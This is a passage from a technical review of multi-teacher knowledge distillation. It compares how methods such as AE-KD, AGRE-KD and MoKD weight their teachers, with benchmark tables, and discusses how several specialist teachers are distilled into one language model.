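The two papers by Zhang, Chen and Wang use AE-KD as a baseline and average each result over three runs. The 2022 paper tested seven teacher-student combinations on CIFAR-100, each with three teachers of the same architecture and a smaller student. AE-KD came fourth of five methods in four combinations and last in the other three. CA-MKD came first in all seven, ahead of AE-KD by 0.5 to 2.2 points (1.3 on average). With three teachers of different architectures, AE-KD came second, 1.27 points behind CA-MKD and 0.14 ahead of AVER.

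CA-MKD also trains the student on the teachers' features, whereas this version of AE-KD uses only their outputs. With a MobileNetV2 student and VGG13 teachers, CA-MKD reached 69.41%, compared with 68.91% for AVER and 68.39% for AE-KD. Without its feature loss, CA-MKD reached only 68.11%, so in this case label-based weights on the outputs alone did no better than AVER or AE-KD.

MMKD was the most accurate method in all 16 settings in the 2023 paper, which included photographs of dog breeds and a reduced version of ImageNet. On average, it beat the output version of AE-KD by 1.7 points and the feature version by 1.6, so MMKD's use of features does not explain the gap.

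The comparison with AVER is the more direct test of AE-KD's weights. Across the 24 settings in the two papers, the output version of AE-KD beat AVER in nine and was 0.15 points worse on average. These later tests did not reproduce the consistent advantage in the 2020 paper, where Du and colleagues found it better in all 30 comparisons. However, the later tests come from a single research group, and some teacher-student pairs appear in both of its papers. The group was also promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune AE-KD's cap, though for the 2022 tests it used the code that Du and colleagues released.

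AE-KD did worst when the ensemble contained a weak teacher. The 2023 paper tested six ensembles of mixed architectures on CIFAR-100. Three of them included a ResNet8 with an accuracy of only 59.32%:

| Weakest teacher | Teachers | Student | AVER (%) | AE-KD (%) | Difference | MMKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 (59.32%) | 3 | ResNet8x4 | 75.16 | 73.93 | −1.23 | 76.29 |
| ResNet8 (59.32%) | 5 | VGG8 | 74.47 | 73.53 | −0.94 | 75.42 |
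| ResNet8 (59.32%) | 5 | MobileNetV2 | 69.41 | 69.28 | −0.13 | 71.30 |
| VGG11 (71.52%) | 3 | VGG8 | 73.59 | 73.45 | −0.14 | 75.78 |
| VGG11 (71.52%) | 5 | VGG8 | 74.48 | 74.90 | +0.42 | 75.78 |
| ResNet56 (73.47%) | 3 | VGG8 | 75.11 | 75.17 | +0.06 | 76.21 |

The second and fifth rows are close to a controlled experiment because they have the same student and four of the five teachers are of the same type. The fifth row replaces the ResNet8 with a ResNet20x4 that has 78.39% accuracy. This swap raised the student's accuracy by 1.37 points under AE-KD and by 0.01 under AVER. The result is consistent with the weak-teacher objection, since AE-KD can give a poor teacher more than an equal share of the weight. Zhang, Chen and Wang did not record the weights, so the tests don't show directly that AE-KD did this with the ResNet8.

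### Steering away from a biased model

Kenfack and colleagues keep the idea of comparing gradients but add a reference point. A network trained in the ordinary way on the bird photographs described earlier learns to rely on the background. Their method, AGRE-KD, uses such a network as a deliberately biased model and favours teachers that pull the student away from it. Let gₘ be the gradient of teacher m's loss on one image, and g_b the gradient for imitating the biased model. The weight of teacher m is proportional to

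1 − cos(angle between gₘ and g_b)

With cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, three teachers would get 4%, 33% and 63% of the weight. The formula and the algorithm both give more weight to teachers with lower cosines, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, which Kenfack and colleagues consider too noisy to use. When they included the lengths, accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 86.8% to 81.5% on the birds and from 90.9% to 87.9% on CelebA.

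In their experiments, the rule can only keep or drop each teacher, because all three tasks have two classes. With two classes, the gradient at the student's logits always has the form (a, −a), so on a single image two teachers' gradients point in either the same direction or opposite directions. By the chain rule, the same is true of the gradients for the student's parameters, so every cosine is 1 or −1. The rule drops each teacher whose gradient points in the same direction as the biased model's and averages the others. If it drops every teacher, all the weights are zero and a program needs a fallback.

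Kenfack and colleagues used ten teachers, either trained normally or debiased by retraining their last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The third task was to detect toxic comments. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any group in each dataset. The labels-only column shows results for a student trained without teachers, and in the debiased rows that student's own last layer was retrained.

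| Dataset | Debiased | Labels only (%) | AVER (%) | AE-KD (%) | AGRE-KD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No | 54.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 55.0 |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 86.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| CelebA hair colour | No | 32.3 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| CelebA hair colour | Yes | 88.9 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| CivilComments | No | 75.5 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

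With debiased teachers, AE-KD beat AVER by 2.1 points on the bird dataset and 4.1 on CelebA. This is the best outside evidence that its weights help. The distilled students were trained without a label loss, so the gain cannot come from AE-KD's shorter gradient giving the labels more influence, as it might have in the 2020 experiments. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the gain to how AE-KD handles disagreement between teachers.

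However, the student trained on labels alone did better than AE-KD in all six rows. AGRE-KD beat that student in the four image rows but not on the comments. The results are averages over three runs, and some vary by several points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

AGRE-KD also requires knowing that the data contain a misleading pattern and having a model that relies on it. Any ordinarily trained network seems to work as that model, since its architecture made little difference. The method's advantage was clearest in ensembles that mixed biased and debiased teachers. With one debiased teacher among five, it preserved much more accuracy on the worst-performing group than the other methods, which followed the biased majority. GOVERN, a 2024 method, averages only the teachers whose gradients agree with the majority, so it could follow a biased majority even more closely.

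### MGDA for vision-language teachers

*AMMKD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies MGDA to two teachers based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The objective for each teacher combines a loss for matching images to text with a loss for matching text to images. *AMMKD* doesn't cap the weights. Li and colleagues expect MGDA to reduce the influence of noisy teachers, which was Du and colleagues' reason for introducing a cap.

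AMMKD combines MGDA with weights based on how well each teacher's view of an image matches the text of its label. On small ImageNet photographs, flowers and human actions, it beat equal weights by 10.1, 5.5 and 1.6 points. It beat the label-matching weights alone by 1.4 to 3.2 points, which is probably closer to MGDA's own contribution. But in another of the paper's tests, the whole weighting scheme gained only 1.2 points on flowers, instead of 5.5. The paper does not compare AMMKD with AE-KD, so it does not show whether dropping the cap helped.

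Adding a third teacher lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra teacher added redundant or conflicting knowledge. MGDA may also have contributed, since an additional gradient either shortens its combined gradient or leaves it unchanged.

### The label loss as an objective

AE-KD balances the teachers against the labels with a fixed coefficient. MoKD, by Hayder and colleagues, instead treats the label loss and the distillation loss from a single teacher as two objectives. Like FAMO, it applies the minimum-norm rule to the logarithms of the losses. Most of its distillation losses can reach zero, so it largely avoids the problem that cross-entropy with a soft teacher causes when the rule uses logarithms.

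Hayder and colleagues give a closed form for the two weights but omit the requirement that they be non-negative. The resulting direction still lowers both losses, though sometimes much more slowly than MGDA's. For the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (3, 1), the unclipped formula gives the direction (0.2, −0.4), whose inner product with each gradient is 0.2. Under MGDA, the inner products are 1 and 3. They train their models with FAMO's shortcut, which keeps the weights positive.

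The paper also claims that the combined gradient is never shorter than about 0.71 times the shorter of the two gradients, but this is false when the gradients conflict. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) both have length about 1, but their combined gradient is (0, 0.1), which has length 0.1. The proof assumes that the gradients' inner product is not negative, so it excludes the conflicting gradients that the method is meant to handle.

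On ImageNet, a RegNetY-160 with 82.6% accuracy taught two small vision transformers for 300 epochs. VkD, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses an orthogonal projection to align the student's features with the teacher's.

| Student | No teacher (%) | Ordinary distillation (%) | VkD (%) | MoKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.2 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

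MoKD also changes how the student's and teacher's features are aligned, so the gains over VkD do not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. The paper separates the two effects only for object detection, where all the changes together raised average precision from 41.8 to 43.7. Multi-objective weighting accounted for 0.3 of those 1.9 points.

Unlike the 2020 paper on AE-KD, the MoKD paper measures gradient conflict. Over 500 training steps on object detection, the label and distillation gradients often conflicted under VkD, and the label gradient was much longer. Both the conflict and the difference in length were smaller under MoKD. MoKD's weights first favoured the distillation loss and later shifted towards the label loss, so a fixed coefficient could not reproduce them.

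AE-KD used gradient-based multi-task optimisation for distillation in 2020, although Hayder and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no distillation method before theirs had done so. In *Adaptive Distillation*, Chennupati, Kamani and colleagues (2021) also tested the minimum-norm rule on several distillation losses from one teacher, including one that matched output probabilities and another that matched inner features. They preferred to learn a weight for each loss, with a penalty that pushes the weight towards the reciprocal of the loss, which amounts to minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses.

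That simpler method beat the minimum-norm rule in all nine comparisons, which covered classification, segmentation and detection. On CIFAR-100 its error was 20.04%, compared with 21.58% for the minimum-norm rule and 21.75% for equal weights. The minimum-norm rule did worst on Cityscapes, where its segmentation score was 68.99, compared with 73.42 for a student without distillation and 74.38 for equal weights. Chennupati and colleagues combined the minimum-norm update with the label gradient at a fixed weight, as AE-KD does, so the rule could not prevent harm to the main task.

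### Language models with one teacher per prompt

Developers of large language models often train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and safety, and then distil them into one model. A common method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and a teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). At each position the student minimises

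Σₖ pˢ[k] log(pˢ[k] / pᵗ[k])

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This loss, the reverse KL divergence, is large when the student gives a high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Because the student trains on its own answers, it gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA among those that use the method.

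Systems with several teachers usually route each prompt to one of them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and sends each prompt to exactly one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and chooses between them by type of task. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) routes each query to the teacher for its domain. On any one answer, the chosen teacher has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so none of these three systems averages the teachers or weights them by their gradients.

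Their reasons are practical. In Solar Open 2, the computation for running teachers does not grow with their number. Twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters do not fit on the accelerators together, so the system keeps one there and swaps in the others from ordinary memory as needed. The Beam developers value the ability to train and evaluate each expert independently. These are not arguments against gradient aggregation itself, but AE-KD would need all twelve teachers to score every answer, which would take about twelve times the computation.

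AE-KD's weights would probably also work badly for specialist teachers. On a mathematics prompt, the mathematics specialist may differ most from the student, while the other specialists remain closer to the model they all started from. AE-KD would then favour the teachers with the least to add. Routing avoids this because developers already know which teacher is meant for which prompt. They have no such information for 25 copies of a resnet56.

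Domains can still conflict under routing. A batch can contain both mathematics and safety prompts, and their gradients may pull the shared parameters in different directions. The update averages these gradients, so routing is in effect scalarization, with each domain's share of the prompts acting as a fixed weight, as the share of French examples did in the translation experiments of Xin and colleagues.

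The recent literature discusses different problems. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) notes that a teacher's feedback becomes less reliable as its output distribution moves away from the student's. Distillation can also erode what the student already knows. To counter this in Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a similar safeguard.

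*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) measured both effects. A student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from specialists of the same size or from specialists with 8 billion. With the smaller specialists, all four methods recovered at least 94% of the specialists' performance in their own domains. The table shows one set of tests with the larger ones:

| Method | Recovered in the specialists' domains (%) | Loss in other domains (points) |
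|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 99.3 | 14.8 |
| Matching probabilities on fixed data | 93.0 | 11.7 |
| Offline version of multi-teacher distillation | 78.9 | 1.1 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 73.3 | 3.3 |

The methods that transferred the most from the larger specialists also caused the most forgetting. None of the four methods treats the student's existing abilities as an objective that the update must not harm. Gradient aggregation could supply this kind of constraint.

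Weak teachers also remain a problem. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could leave the student worse than it started if every teacher was accepted without checks. Even when the method checked the teachers first, one student's overall score did not improve.

Averaging the specialists' parameters is an alternative that needs less compute because it requires no further training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites a study in which this recovered most of the gains of multi-teacher distillation. Both that paper and *Branch and Consolidate* start distillation from a merged model, which brings the student closer to its teachers before training begins.
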